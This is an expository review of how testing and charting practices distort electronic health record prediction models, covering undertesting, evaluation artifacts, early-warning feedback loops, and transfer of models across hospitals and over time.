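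Yan (2025), in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, defines an outcome's *observability* as the probability that the record captures it when it occurs. An observation feature can predict a recorded diagnosis because it is associated with the outcome itself or with the outcome's observability. A high count of creatinine tests might mark patients with failing kidneys, or it might mark patients whose doctors will keep testing and so find more brief rises. Only the first association would remain if all patients were tested on the same schedule. Evidence that observation features predict death is therefore more convincing than evidence that they predict kidney injury, because detecting a death doesn't depend on creatinine testing.

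Outcomes can also go unrecorded because care happens elsewhere. Yan studied 30-day readmission among patients with end-stage kidney disease, using 5,564 hospital stays at Duke University Health System. Duke's records would not show a readmission to a different hospital, but Medicare claims do, so Yan took claims for 53,009 stays across North Carolina and gave more weight to those that resembled Duke's.

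| Patients | Readmission rate in Duke's records | Estimated true rate | Estimated observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25.1% | 27.4% | 91.6% |
| Men | 24.8% | 25.3% | 98.0% |
| Women | 25.6% | 30.5% | 83.9% |

In Duke's records, men and women appear to have almost the same risk, but their estimated true rates differ by about five percentage points. A model fitted to those records would miss most of this difference. The estimates assume that the weighting made the two sets of patients comparable. The claims also cover 2014 to 2018, while the Duke stays cover 2015 to 2022, so a real change in readmissions over time could explain part of the gap between claims and records.

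### When one group gets fewer tests

Developers of models for sepsis and hospital-acquired infections often label untested patients as negative. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) examine the effects of this practice when testing rates differ between groups of patients, a situation they call *disparate censorship*. A group may be tested less because it is healthier, so they use *undertesting* only when testing rates differ between patients at the same risk.

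Chang and colleagues compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients in MIMIC-IV. Black patients were less likely to have blood counts, basic metabolic panels, blood cultures, chest X-rays, arterial blood gases and a test for heart failure. Chang and colleagues say that this does not prove undertesting, and the raw rates do not show how much the two groups differed in risk.

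A model fitted to labels with missing cases can still rank patients in roughly the right order if doctors test everyone above a certain level of risk, because the cases they miss are the ones at lowest risk. Chang and colleagues simulated this with ten inputs and a condition that was present whenever a score built from the inputs reached 5. They raised the score at which one group got tested from 5 to as much as 7. The difference in AUROC between the groups grew as testing fell in the higher-risk group, but it never exceeded 0.01 when testing fell in the lower-risk group, which had few cases to miss.

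Gaps also appeared when the signs of disease differed between the groups and the testing rule did not account for the difference. For example, heart attacks can present differently in women and men. If doctors order cardiac tests based on the signs typical of men, some women at high risk will go untested, and a model will learn that their symptoms are harmless.

These results concern ranking, in a simulation where the inputs determine exactly who has the condition. Undertesting harms calibration more easily than ranking, because every missed case lowers the recorded risk even if the order of patients stays the same. Equal performance in two groups is also weak evidence that the model estimates risk correctly. If the groups have the same inputs and risks, Chang and colleagues expect no performance gap between them even with undertesting, but the model can understate the risk in both.

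They also warn that a model can perpetuate the undertesting in its training data. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 cases of a disease. A hospital tests a random 800 patients in the first group and 400 in the second, and so records 80 and 40 cases. A model that can distinguish the groups will predict risks of 8% and 4%. If the hospital then divides the next year's 1,200 tests in proportion to predicted risk, the groups will again get 800 and 400 tests, and the hospital will find 80 and 40 cases. The model will look perfectly calibrated every year, although both groups have a true risk of 10%.

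### How evaluation inherits the problem

Someone who checks a model against recorded outcomes has the same incomplete labels as the developer. Yan simulated two equally large groups to show how badly this can mislead. The true risk did not depend on group, but the record captured nearly all events in one and about 27% in the other. Yan fitted one model with group as an input and one without.

The model that included group looked much better on recorded outcomes, with a difference in average calibration between the groups of 0.002, compared with 0.366 for the model without group. The order reversed on true outcomes. The model without group understated risk equally in both groups, while the predictions of the model with group were nearly right for the fully recorded group and far too low for the other. The difference in AUROC between the groups was 0.152 for both models, so it did not help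 in choosing between them.

Yan also simulated the opposite case, in which group affected the true risk and the record captured events equally well in both groups. Adding group as an input again reduced the difference in recorded calibration, from 0.130 to 0.0004, and this time it was the right choice. Recorded outcomes look the same in the two cases, so a developer needs other evidence about how outcomes entered the record, such as insurance claims or a sample of patients tested regardless of risk.

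How much a patient is observed can distort an evaluation even if every label is correct. A sepsis model may produce a new score every hour, so evaluators have to decide how to turn a patient's scores into one result. In *peak-score evaluation*, they use the highest score. This mimics an alarm that sounds once a score crosses a threshold, but patients with longer records are more likely to have a high score by chance.

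When each patient is judged by their highest score, the AUROC depends partly on how many scores each patient has. Suppose a useless model produces an independent random score every hour. Each septic patient has 24 scores before sepsis begins, and each patient without sepsis, called a control, has 72 before discharge. In a pair of one septic patient and one control, the highest of the 96 scores is equally likely to be any of them, so it belongs to the septic patient with probability 24/96. The AUROC is therefore 0.25 instead of the 0.5 expected of a useless model. If the septic patients had 72 scores and the controls had 24, the AUROC would be 0.75. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, which weakens the effect. Still, a hospital that started calculating scores every 15 minutes could raise its patients' highest scores without any change in their health.

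In the Berlin study, a septic patient's scores stopped when sepsis began, while a control's continued until discharge or the seventh day. To make the records more comparable, the investigators paired each control with a septic patient and ended the control's record at the hour when that patient developed sepsis. This *onset matching* raised the peak-score AUROC by 0.08 in Berlin and 0.04 in MIMIC-IV, which fits their explanation that longer records had inflated the controls' peaks. However, the pairing can only shorten a control's record, so it may have overcorrected by leaving some controls with fewer scores than the septic patients.

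Matching had the opposite effect on two other methods in MIMIC-IV, lowering the AUROC by 0.14 when the investigators used a single score from six hours before onset and by 0.06 when they used every hourly score. Without matching, the controls' scores included some from the hours just before discharge, when patients are usually stable and easy to classify. The investigators prefer using every hourly score because that is closest to how staff would monitor patients.

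### Tests that lead to treatment

In all these examples, testing only reveals illness. A test can also lead to treatment, and then more testing changes how many patients fall ill or die. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 patients have an infection, and a hospital expands testing from a random quarter of patients to a random three-quarters. Suppose the outcome is death, with the same risks as before (30% for infected patients and 5% for the others), and treatment would halve the risk for infected patients.

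| | A quarter tested | Three-quarters tested |
|---|---|---|
| True infections | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded infections | 50 | 150 |
| Expected deaths if nobody acts on the results | 100 | 100 |
| Expected deaths if staff treat everyone who tests positive | 92.5 | 77.5 |

A model trained on the first period's records to predict infections would now appear to understate the risk by a factor of three, although the true rate of infection has not changed. A model that predicted deaths from inputs such as age and pulse would actually overstate the risk by about a fifth if staff acted on the test results. Recalibration is appropriate for the second model, but the lower risk it would then predict depends on the wider testing, so it would not justify testing less.

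This second route also may not fit the formal definition of an observation shift. Jeanselme and colleagues hold q(Y | X, E, O) fixed, but O includes only the tests done before the prediction. A hospital that starts testing more often will usually also test more after the prediction, and some of those later results will lead to treatment. A patient seen after the change would then have a different risk from a patient with the same X, E and O seen before it. The risk would also change if staff began to act faster on the same results.

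In their analysis of what can be learned from health records, Shahin and colleagues make a stricter assumption that, given the patient's full physiology and the hospital, whether a test is ordered is unrelated to the outcome. Treatment prompted by a result would violate this assumption. So would a death before blood can be drawn, because the death would explain the missing test. They handle early deaths by counting outcomes only from the end of the testing period. This does not remove the effect of treatment, and the recorded values also partly reflect treatments already given.

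### The curse of knowing

A prediction model can change who gets tested. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, Groenwold's 2020 commentary, calls one form of this "the curse of knowing". A family doctor may leave cholesterol unmeasured in patients who seem at low risk of heart disease, so a model trained on such records associates a missing result with low risk. Once doctors know that the model uses cholesterol, they may measure it in more patients, and a missing result then no longer indicates low risk as reliably as before.

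Groenwold illustrated the consequences with 20,000 synthetic patients. Each had one measurable predictor, P, and one factor that nobody recorded, U, both drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The risk of the outcome, which averaged about 34%, was

1 / (1 + exp(−(−5 + 3P + 5U)))

and the probability that P was missing was

1 / (1 + exp(−(3 − 2P − 2U − 4PU)))

About half of the patients therefore had no measurement of P, mostly those with low values of P and U. Under these conditions, a logistic regression with a missingness indicator predicted better than a model fitted to complete data, because the absence of a P measurement gave information about U. Groenwold then applied the missing-indicator model to another 20,000 patients under four measurement policies. The formulas imply roughly the following average predictions.

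| Who has P measured | Prediction if measured | Prediction if missing | Average prediction | True average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patient as before | 50% | 20% | 34% | 34% |
| Everyone | 45% | – | 45% | 34% |
| A random half | 45% | 20% | 32% | 34% |
| No one | – | 20% | 20% | 34% |

If doctors respond to the model by measuring P in everyone, the model overstates the average risk by about a third. If they measure P at random, the average prediction looks nearly right, but the model predicts different risks for measured and unmeasured patients, even though both groups have an average risk of 34%. Groenwold reports poor discrimination in that scenario. Multiple imputation seemed to do better there, though no method was best under all four policies.

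The simulation imposed each new policy, so it shows what would happen if doctors changed their behaviour, but not how often they do. Groenwold expects that to depend on how doctors use the model. A paper score chart lists its predictors, whereas software that only flags high-risk patients can leave doctors unaware of its inputs, so their testing habits may stay the same. Hiding the inputs seems to offer limited protection, though, because a doctor who sees a flag may still order more tests without knowing what triggered it, and those tests become inputs to the next prediction.

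### Nurses' charting as a warning signal

The CONCERN early-warning system is a good test of these worries because it relies on observation features by design. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check and chart more often, sometimes before the vital signs change. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes the system's inputs, which include how often nurses record vital signs, comment on them and write notes, what the notes contain, and whether nurses give as-needed drugs or withhold drugs. A logistic regression turns the past 12 hours of this activity into a score, which staff see in the patient list as green, yellow or red. On past records, CONCERN performed about as well as a common score based on vital-sign values, and it detected deterioration 42 hours earlier.

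A trial then compared hospital units that saw the score with units that gave usual care. The investigators randomised whole units because randomising individuals could have mixed the two groups as clinicians moved around a hospital. The trial covered 74 units in two health systems and 60,893 hospital encounters over a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports that with CONCERN, the risk of death was 35.6% lower, stays were 11.2% shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, while the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher.

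The result for deaths is strong evidence of benefit, because a hospital records a death whether or not anyone was monitoring the patient closely. The result for sepsis is harder to interpret because the diagnosis depends on testing. But closer attention would normally uncover more sepsis, so better detection is unlikely to explain a fall in diagnoses.

Rossetti and colleagues had hoped that unplanned transfers would fall. The rise suggests that staff acted on the warnings, and with fewer deaths it looks like a benefit. But it complicates later evaluation of the model, because the developers trained CONCERN to predict these transfers, along with emergency team calls, cardiac arrest, sepsis and death. If a doctor transfers a patient because of a yellow score, the score has helped cause the event it predicted.

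The extra transfers also affect a follow-up analysis of 1,013 encounters with an unplanned transfer. Patients from CONCERN units were less likely to die than those from usual-care units. Earlier treatment could explain this, but so could a lower threshold for transfer, which would bring less severely ill patients into the CONCERN group. The comparison of all patients in the trial does not have this weakness.

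There are good reasons to expect that using the CONCERN score could change the charting it is based on. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which sets out the framework behind CONCERN, notes that other staff rarely look at what nurses document. Before CONCERN, charting was therefore a by-product of nurses' concern and had little effect on anyone else. Now it can turn an icon yellow in front of the whole team, and a double click shows which factors contributed, so a nurse who wants a doctor to come could learn to chart more.

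The loop could also run without any such intention. Suppose nurses on a unit normally take three sets of vital signs in 12 hours, and five sets turn a patient's icon yellow. A worried nurse takes five. By the next shift the patient has recovered, but the yellow icon prompts the new nurse to take two extra sets, so the icon stays yellow. Rossetti and colleagues expect more surveillance of yellow patients, which is part of how the system should help. They also acknowledge that staff might overlook green patients. Staff would then chart less for those patients, which would tend to keep them green.

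The developers set the thresholds so that only a small share of patients would be red and a somewhat larger share yellow, which limits the damage. If every nurse began to chart twice as much, thresholds that kept those shares constant would prevent a large increase in warnings, but they would not correct a loop that affected only some patients.

The first phase of the published protocol was meant to study how staff adopted the score and adjusted to it, with updates to the model between phases. In the last phase, the software would keep calculating scores without displaying them. Investigators could then measure the feedback directly by comparing nurses' charting for similar patients with the score visible and hidden. The results for deaths and transfers cannot measure this feedback separately, but they include the effect of whatever feedback occurred during the year, so it was not strong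 enough to cancel the benefit. A later study supported the same modelling approach in eICU, but those records date from 2014 and 2015, before any nurse could have responded to a CONCERN score.

Feedback could do more harm when developers refit the model. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients with a certain charting pattern would die without a warning, and that prompt care after a warning reduces this to 12. A model refitted to the new records would give these patients a risk of 12%. If fewer of them then got a warning, more would die. Rossetti and colleagues point out that an early-warning system can seem less effective than it is when timely care saves patients. Records from units where the software ran without showing warnings would avoid this problem, but a hospital that believes the trial's results has little reason to withhold warnings from any unit.

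## Moving a model to another hospital or a later period

Testing habits can differ from those in a model's development data even when the model did not cause the difference. This can happen when another hospital adopts the model or when its own hospital's routines change over the years. In *external validation*, evaluators apply a finished model to patients from a place or period that the developers did not use. *Temporal validation* is external validation at the same hospital with later patients. In either case, evaluators must keep the model unchanged, including the values it uses to replace missing data. If they refit any part of it, they measure the performance of an updated model instead of the original.

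Clinical and machine-learning researchers tend to explain a failed validation differently, according to *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*. Machine-learning researchers compare the distributions of inputs and outcomes in the two datasets. Clinical researchers start from an assumed larger population and ask how each dataset came from it. Explaining an observation shift requires both approaches, because comparing distributions shows that the datasets differ but not whether the patients or the testing habits caused the difference.

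### What changes along with testing

A new hospital differs in its patients, treatments and definitions of variables as well as its testing habits. *Dynamic prognostic prediction in sepsis using longitudinal blood gas trajectories* shows how hard it is to separate the effects of these differences. The investigators used repeated arterial blood gas tests from MIMIC-IV and eICU. They warn that how often patients were tested may have depended on how ill they were, on treatments such as mechanical ventilation and dialysis, and on how doctors chose to monitor them. A series of results may therefore reflect treatment and monitoring as well as physiology.

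The starting point also differed, because the investigators could not tell from eICU exactly when sepsis began and counted from admission to intensive care instead. Patients may therefore have been at different stages of illness on day 0. If a model predicted less well in eICU, any of these differences could be the reason.

Some definitions can't be reconciled. Pike left out the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for level of consciousness, partly because the databases differed in which components they held and how they coded them.

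Comparing the recorded values at two hospitals does not establish the cause either. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* compares the distributions of sepsis-related inputs in MIMIC-III and an Amsterdam intensive-care database, after averaging each input over time for each patient. Averaging simplifies the comparison but hides how often staff took each measurement, since a patient with two lactate results can have the same average as a patient with twenty. A higher typical lactate could mean that a hospital has sicker patients, or that it tests only the patients who look sickest.

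Evaluators can learn more by comparing models with different inputs on the same patients. The table gives hypothetical AUROCs for two models, one that uses only physiological features and one that also uses observation features.

| Inputs | Original hospital | New hospital, model unchanged | New hospital, model refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological features | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Physiological and observation features | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

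The first model's AUROC could have fallen from 0.80 to 0.76 for any reason. But both models were tested on the same new patients, with the same treatments and outcome definitions, yet adding observation features raised the AUROC by 0.04 at the original hospital and lowered it by 0.03 at the new one. After refitting, the features helped again, so they are still informative at the new hospital but need different weights. Pike found roughly this pattern when moving models from Boston to eICU.

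The comparison shows which inputs are failing, but it doesn't prove that testing habits are the cause. For instance, the new hospital might prefer a drug that requires frequent blood tests even in patients who are doing well. This difference in treatment would make a high test count a weaker sign of danger.

Results from a single dataset can't replace this comparison because they provide only the first column. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, models that predicted death from measured values had an AUROC of 0.85 in cross-validation. Models that used only the frequency of measurement and the share of missing data reached 0.76, and models that used both kinds of input reached 0.86. Another hospital would need to know whether the models without measured values would still reach 0.76 on its own patients.

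### Three cohorts in Boston and Memphis

Researchers at Harvard, New York University, Emory University and the University of Tennessee tested this in 2021 by predicting when patients would start vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure and are often used when intravenous fluids have not worked. One cohort came from intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston between 2008 and 2012. The other two came from intensive care and the general wards at Methodist Le Bonheur Healthcare in Memphis between July 2016 and April 2018. The researchers excluded anyone who started vasopressors within six hours of admission.

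The models had up to 97 inputs. Of these, 35 indicated whether staff had taken a particular measurement in the past hour, in the past eight hours or at any time. The other 62, the physiological features, were age, the latest values of 30 vital signs and laboratory tests, and the squares of all 31, which let a model assign high risk to both very low and very high values. The researchers replaced missing values with values from the normal range.

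For each cohort, they fitted logistic regressions to predict the start of vasopressors, using the physiological features alone, the indicators alone, or both. They fitted a separate regression for each interval from 1 to 12 hours ahead, then applied every model to all three cohorts.

Lactate testing shows how much practice differed. Lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen, so doctors often measure it in patients who may be going into shock. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

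| Cohort | Admissions | Started vasopressors | Had lactate measured in the first 24 hours | Started vasopressors, if lactate measured | Started vasopressors, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston intensive care | 12,999 | 11.5% | 65.8% | 14.8% | 5.2% |
| Memphis intensive care | 2,137 | 12.4% | 11.1% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Memphis general wards | 59,750 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 0.8% |

The two intensive-care cohorts had almost the same overall rate of vasopressor use, but the risk for patients without a lactate test differed greatly. In Boston, these patients had less than half the average risk. In Memphis, where 89% of intensive-care patients had no lactate result, their risk was close to average. Applying Boston's rates for patients with and without a lactate test to Memphis would give an average prediction of 6.3%, about half the true rate.

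These rates differ somewhat from those in the data a model would receive in use. Some patients may have had lactate measured after vasopressors began, which would exaggerate the link between the two. The Memphis data may also have missed results from bedside machines, which could explain some of the difference between the hospitals. Still, the gap between 66% and 11% is large enough that a model developed in Boston would receive a very different mix of indicators in Memphis.

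Models with both kinds of input always did best at the hospital that supplied the data. Their AUROCs for predictions four hours ahead were 0.889 in Boston intensive care, 0.822 in Memphis intensive care and 0.862 on the Memphis wards. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tested the models on the same patients they used to fit them. The risk of overfitting was greatest in Memphis intensive care, where only 265 patients started vasopressors.

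Models that used only indicators generally performed worst on other cohorts. The models trained in Boston ranked patients there about as well as the physiological models did for predictions up to six hours ahead, but in Memphis they often did no better than chance.

The combined models are a more practical test because few developers would discard the measured values. Within Memphis, the researchers applied intensive-care models to the wards and ward models to intensive care, at 12 intervals each. The combined model had a higher AUROC than the physiological model in 21 of 24 comparisons, but when they applied Boston models to the two Memphis cohorts, it did so in only 2 of 24.

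The 24 comparisons are far from independent because the 12 intervals use largely the same patients, so the counts are weaker evidence than they appear. The contrast is still informative. The Memphis wards and intensive care had very different patients, with hospital death rates of 1.8% and 16.8%, yet indicators still helped when a model moved between them. Boston and Memphis intensive care had similar rates of vasopressor use, yet Boston's indicators usually made predictions worse in Memphis. Shared habits within one hospital system therefore explain the pattern better than differences in how ill the patients were, which are a poor explanation on their own.

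The regression weights support that explanation. In the models predicting four hours ahead, the researchers looked for indicators whose weights were statistically significantly positive in one cohort and negative in another. They found five such conflicts between Boston and a Memphis cohort, and one between the two Memphis cohorts. A recent measurement could thus raise the predicted risk in one city and lower it in the other. Some of these conflicts may be due to chance, since the researchers tested many weights without correcting for multiple comparisons and had already used the same data to select the inputs.

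The study does not separate the effect of the observation process from other differences between the hospitals. The Memphis data were several years newer, Black patients made up 53.7% of the Memphis cohorts and 9.5% of the Boston one, and the Boston intensive-care patients had higher severity scores than those in Memphis. The indicators also did not harm every transfer, since the Memphis combined models typically held up better than the Memphis physiological models outside the cohort they were trained on. This may be because the indicators had the strongest signal in Boston, so the Boston models relied on them most.

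### Fitting with indicators, then leaving them out

After seeing these results, the researchers tried a fourth version. They fitted the combined model as before but used only its physiological part to make predictions. When they moved the Boston models to Memphis, this version consistently beat the full combined model. It also often beat the model fitted to physiological features alone, which used the same inputs to predict but had different weights.

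Suppose doctors at a hypothetical hospital order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient.

| Lactate | Patients | Risk of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 30% |
| Normal | 300 | 10% |
| Not tested | 500 | 4% |

A model without an indicator fills in missing lactate values as normal, so it counts 800 patients as having normal lactate. Of these, 30 + 20 = 50 have the outcome, a risk of 6.25%. On an additive scale, the model estimates that high lactate adds 23.75 percentage points to the risk. A model with an indicator estimates that being tested adds 6 points and a high result adds another 20. The first model's estimate for high lactate therefore includes some of the risk associated with doctors' suspicion.

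Suppose that a fast heart rate adds 22 points and is unrelated to lactate or testing. The model without an indicator would rank a patient whose only abnormality is high lactate above one whose only abnormality is a fast heart rate, although the second patient has the higher risk. If a new hospital tests a random half of its patients, the full combined model wrongly adds 6 points for everyone tested. Fitting the model with the indicator, then ignoring the indicator when making predictions, avoids both errors.

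The changes in the Boston models fit this account. When the researchers fitted physiological features alone, they found six cases in which a feature had significant weights of opposite sign in Boston and a Memphis cohort, but only two when they included indicators. The Boston model without indicators also learned an implausible relation between mean arterial pressure and the need for vasopressors. After indicators were added, it learned that lower pressure meant higher risk, as a doctor would expect.

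This makes the usual division between the two kinds of feature less clear. A lactate value is a physiological feature, but its weight can depend on which patients get a lactate test. A model can still depend on testing habits without the indicators, and leaving them out may even hide that dependence in the weights of the remaining inputs.

The method was less useful for the Memphis models, where the full combined version typically did best. If an indicator means much the same on another ward of the same hospital, ignoring it loses useful information. When the Boston models were tested in Boston, dropping the indicators also made predictions worse than using them, and slightly worse than never having fitted them.

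Dropping an indicator can also worsen calibration. In the hypothetical hospital, 11% of patients have the outcome, but without the 6 points for being tested, the model predicts an average risk of 8% (24% for the 200 patients with high lactate and 4% for the other 800). A developer who uses this method should recalibrate the model where it will be used. The adjustment will also be incomplete if doctors' suspicion shows in something other than recent measurements, because the lactate weight will still include part of its effect.

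### Sepsis deaths and kidney injury

Two studies from 2026 extend the comparison to other outcomes. Yamamoto and colleagues, in *Observation-process features are associated with larger domain shift in sepsis mortality prediction*, studied deaths from sepsis in MIMIC-IV and eICU. According to Pike's summary, they found that observation features made models transfer less well. Zou and colleagues, in *From predictive signal to deployable value*, studied acute kidney injury in intensive care and found that these features added little to models that already had the trends in measured values.

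The sepsis result agrees with Pike's own transfer results but does not independently confirm them, because both studies compare data from Beth Israel in Boston with the eICU database. This overlap is common. The systematic review *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* found that 36 of 84 studies used a version of MIMIC as their main source. Boston is also one of the two cities in the vasopressor study, so an unusual testing habit at Beth Israel could influence much of the evidence about transfer.

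The kidney result raises a different objection to observation features. They barely helped, so a developer has little reason to risk a failed transfer by including them. Their small contribution is more surprising because the model could also have used them to predict which patients would get the creatinine tests needed for a diagnosis.

One reason may be that trends already contain much of the same information. A creatinine trend requires at least two tests, so its presence also shows that someone ordered a repeat test. The earlier comparison in MIMIC-IV is consistent with this, since ordering patterns there largely duplicated the information in the test results. A model without observation features may therefore still be affected by a change in testing, even if adding those features improves it only slightly.

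MIMIC-IV and eICU differ in their patients and treatments as well as in their testing. A hospital that wants to know whether changing its own laboratory policy would make a model unreliable therefore needs evidence from groups of patients who differ in fewer other ways.

### A new record system in 2008

Temporal validation keeps the hospital the same, which removes some of the differences between sites. But because the dates in MIMIC-III are shifted, most researchers can only split its patients at random. This mixes early and late patients, so the model is never tested on a later period than the one it was trained on. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues got permission to use the real years and tested models on patients from later years than the training data.

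The investigators used 21,877 first stays in intensive care. The models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would exceed three days. In one part of the study, the investigators trained a model on all patients up to a given year and tested it on the next year's patients, starting with 2003. They compared four kinds of model, including GRU-D, the network that gives older results less weight.

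In 2008, the hospital replaced its intensive-care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, which used different codes for every measurement. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. With the original codes as inputs, a *random forest*, which averages many decision trees, lost up to 0.29 in AUROC for predicting death and 0.10 for predicting a long stay.

Staff still measured heart rates after the switch to the new system, but the measurements were recorded under new codes. The model's inputs included an indicator of whether each measurement was present and the time since it was last taken, so every measurement under an old code now appeared as missing. The new codes were present, but no patient in the earlier training data had them, so the model could not have learned how to weight them. Most models did not recover quickly even when the training data began to include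 patients from the new system. GRU-D began to recover after about two years.

Clinical experts then grouped codes that measured the same thing. This merged the two codes for heart rate, as well as those for finger-stick, serum and whole-blood glucose, reducing 181 measurements to 68 groups. With these groups, the random forest's largest loss in AUROC shrank to 0.06 for death and 0.03 for a long stay. Automated ways of combining the codes worked less well. *Principal component analysis*, which condenses many inputs into a few mathematical combinations, generally did worse than using the original codes.

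Most of the original loss therefore came from changes in how the database coded measurements. In Butler and colleagues' terms, a new code for the same measurement is closest to a definition-level shift, and the remedy was to repair the definition. An evaluator who saw only the fall of 0.29 and the sudden rise in missing values could easily have blamed a change in testing.

The remaining loss of 0.06 is harder to explain. Patients, treatments and testing habits may have changed, and the groups may not have matched the two systems perfectly. Nestor and colleagues found one change that looks more like an observation shift. In 2004, well before the new system, staff suddenly began recording one type of mean arterial blood pressure more often. But every model in the main comparison received information about when measurements were taken. Without a model that lacked this information, we can't tell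 how much it contributed to the loss.

Pike later made that comparison across the same change of system, training models on 12,518 patients from CareVue and testing them on 7,762 from MetaVision. Adding observation features to trends and severity improved predictions. This suggests that observation features can remain useful after a change of software if developers match the variables and the hospital's routines mostly continue. This result is better evidence about observation features than the fall of 0.29, though patients and care could have changed between the two periods.

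### Newer evidence on change over time

Models have continued to lose accuracy in later data. In an analysis of about 50,000 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, the AUROC of one neural network for predicting sepsis fell over roughly a decade from 0.729 to 0.525, little better than chance. The investigators considered both technical changes in the records and changes in clinical care. Because sepsis labels depend partly on testing, the fall may reflect a change in the recorded outcome as well as in the inputs.

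Some kinds of model may lose accuracy more slowly than others. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* concerns models that learn general patterns from many patients' records before developers adapt them to a particular prediction. On tasks where accuracy declined, AUROC fell after five to nine years by an average of 3% for these models and 7% for logistic regressions based on counts of the items in each patient's record. The foundation models' performance and robustness both improved with more records in the initial training.

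Counts change with clinicians' ordering habits, which might explain part of the difference, but the two kinds of model also differ in size, training and how they use the sequence of events. To separate these explanations, investigators would need to train the same kind of model with and without counts and compare how fast each version's performance declined.

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* describes how the data in MIMIC-IV changed over time, tracks the performance of models that predict death, and tests whether the two were associated. If they were, a hospital could use changes in its data as a sign that a model needs checking. The association would not identify the cause, since a new treatment, an older population and a new testing policy can all change the data at the same time as performance falls.

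All of these things can change over ten years. An abrupt change in testing on a known date would be easier to interpret. If a hospital ended routine daily blood counts on 1 March, evaluators could take two existing models, one with observation features and one without, and apply them unchanged to patients from the weeks before and after. The patients, drugs and database codes should be nearly the same in both periods. If only the model with observation features lost accuracy, the new policy would be the most likely reason. The jump in blood pressure recording in 2004 might have allowed a similar test if the investigators had fitted both kinds of model.

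## What agreement between hospitals can and cannot show

Comparing hospitals does not reliably separate the effects of disease from those of local testing practice. A relation between records and outcomes that holds at every hospital can look like biology, and one that varies can look like local practice, because bodies work the same way in Boston and Memphis while laboratory routines differ. Even if a developer keeps only the relations that hold everywhere, a change in testing could still harm the model.

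The idea comes from research on causation. If a set of inputs includes all the direct causes of an outcome, the outcome's distribution given those inputs stays the same when other variables change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, search data from several settings for sets of inputs with this property, called *invariance*. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes invariance as something "we can measure to discover causation". *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025) suggests that invariant features in health records from several institutions should lead to a better understanding of disease.

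In *Toward universal representations of the living*, Vallée (2026) treats how often tests are ordered as local practice, and linked changes in heart rate, blood pressure and lactate as physiology. Vallée adds that invariance doesn't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere, and isn't always necessary for it to do so.

Others reason in the opposite direction, treating poor transfer as evidence of local practice. In *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) trained models on MIMIC-III to predict blood pressure and tested them on eICU. They concluded that laboratory features capture "institution-specific rather than universal" relationships. Their results do not support this, because removing those features made the predictions on eICU slightly worse. R², the share of variation that a model explains, fell from −0.024 for the full model to −0.049 without laboratory features. R² is negative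 when a model does worse than predicting the average.

In a theoretical paper from November 2026, Shahin and colleagues prove that, even with better data, neither agreement nor disagreement between hospitals can establish whether the underlying biology is the same.

### A result that exists only if someone orders the test

The proofs use six quantities.

- B is the patient's true physiological state, which nobody observes in full.
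- H is the hospital, which affects both who the patients are and which tests they get.
- S is 1 if staff do a test and 0 if they do not. It depends on a clinician's unrecorded intention to order the test, and on whether the patient dies or leaves first.
- V is the recorded result, which exists only if S is 1.
- R is a learned summary of the record, such as a risk flag or the internal state of a neural network.
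- Y is the outcome.

(The paper writes Z*, E and Z for B, H and R.)

The definition of V reflects the paper's distinction between missing and undefined results. A patient's lactate result is missing if a laboratory measured it and then lost it, but undefined if nobody drew blood. *ICYM2I* (2025) corrects estimates of how informative each type of data is when some of it is missing at random. Shahin and colleagues point out that this kind of correction applies to values that exist but went unobserved, not to undefined results.

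Separating how well a lactate value predicts the outcome from how well the test order predicts it requires defining "value". It can mean the level in the blood, L, which every patient has but which is unknown in untested patients, or the recorded result, V, which exists only for tested patients.

Suppose a hospital measures lactate in 500 of 1,000 patients. Of the 250 with a high level, 100 die, and of the 250 with a normal level, 25 die. Among the 500 untested patients, 50 die. The hospital cannot tell from its records how well lactate would predict death in the untested patients. High lactate might be equally common in those who die and those who survive, in which case knowing it would add nothing. Or nearly all of the 50 who die and hardly any of the 450 survivors might have it, in which case it would predict death almost perfectly.

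*Mutual information*, I, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If U is the uncertainty about the outcome among untested patients, the information that the level adds to the order can be anywhere from

P(S = 1) × I(Y; L | S = 1)

to almost

P(S = 1) × I(Y; L | S = 1) + P(S = 0) × U

In the example, this range runs from 0.046 to 0.280 bits. Recruiting more patients would not narrow it, because the untested patients' lactate levels would still be unknown. An analyst could assume that lactate predicts death equally well in tested and untested patients, but could not confirm this from the records. The assumption may be wrong, because doctors choose whom to test partly by other signs of danger.

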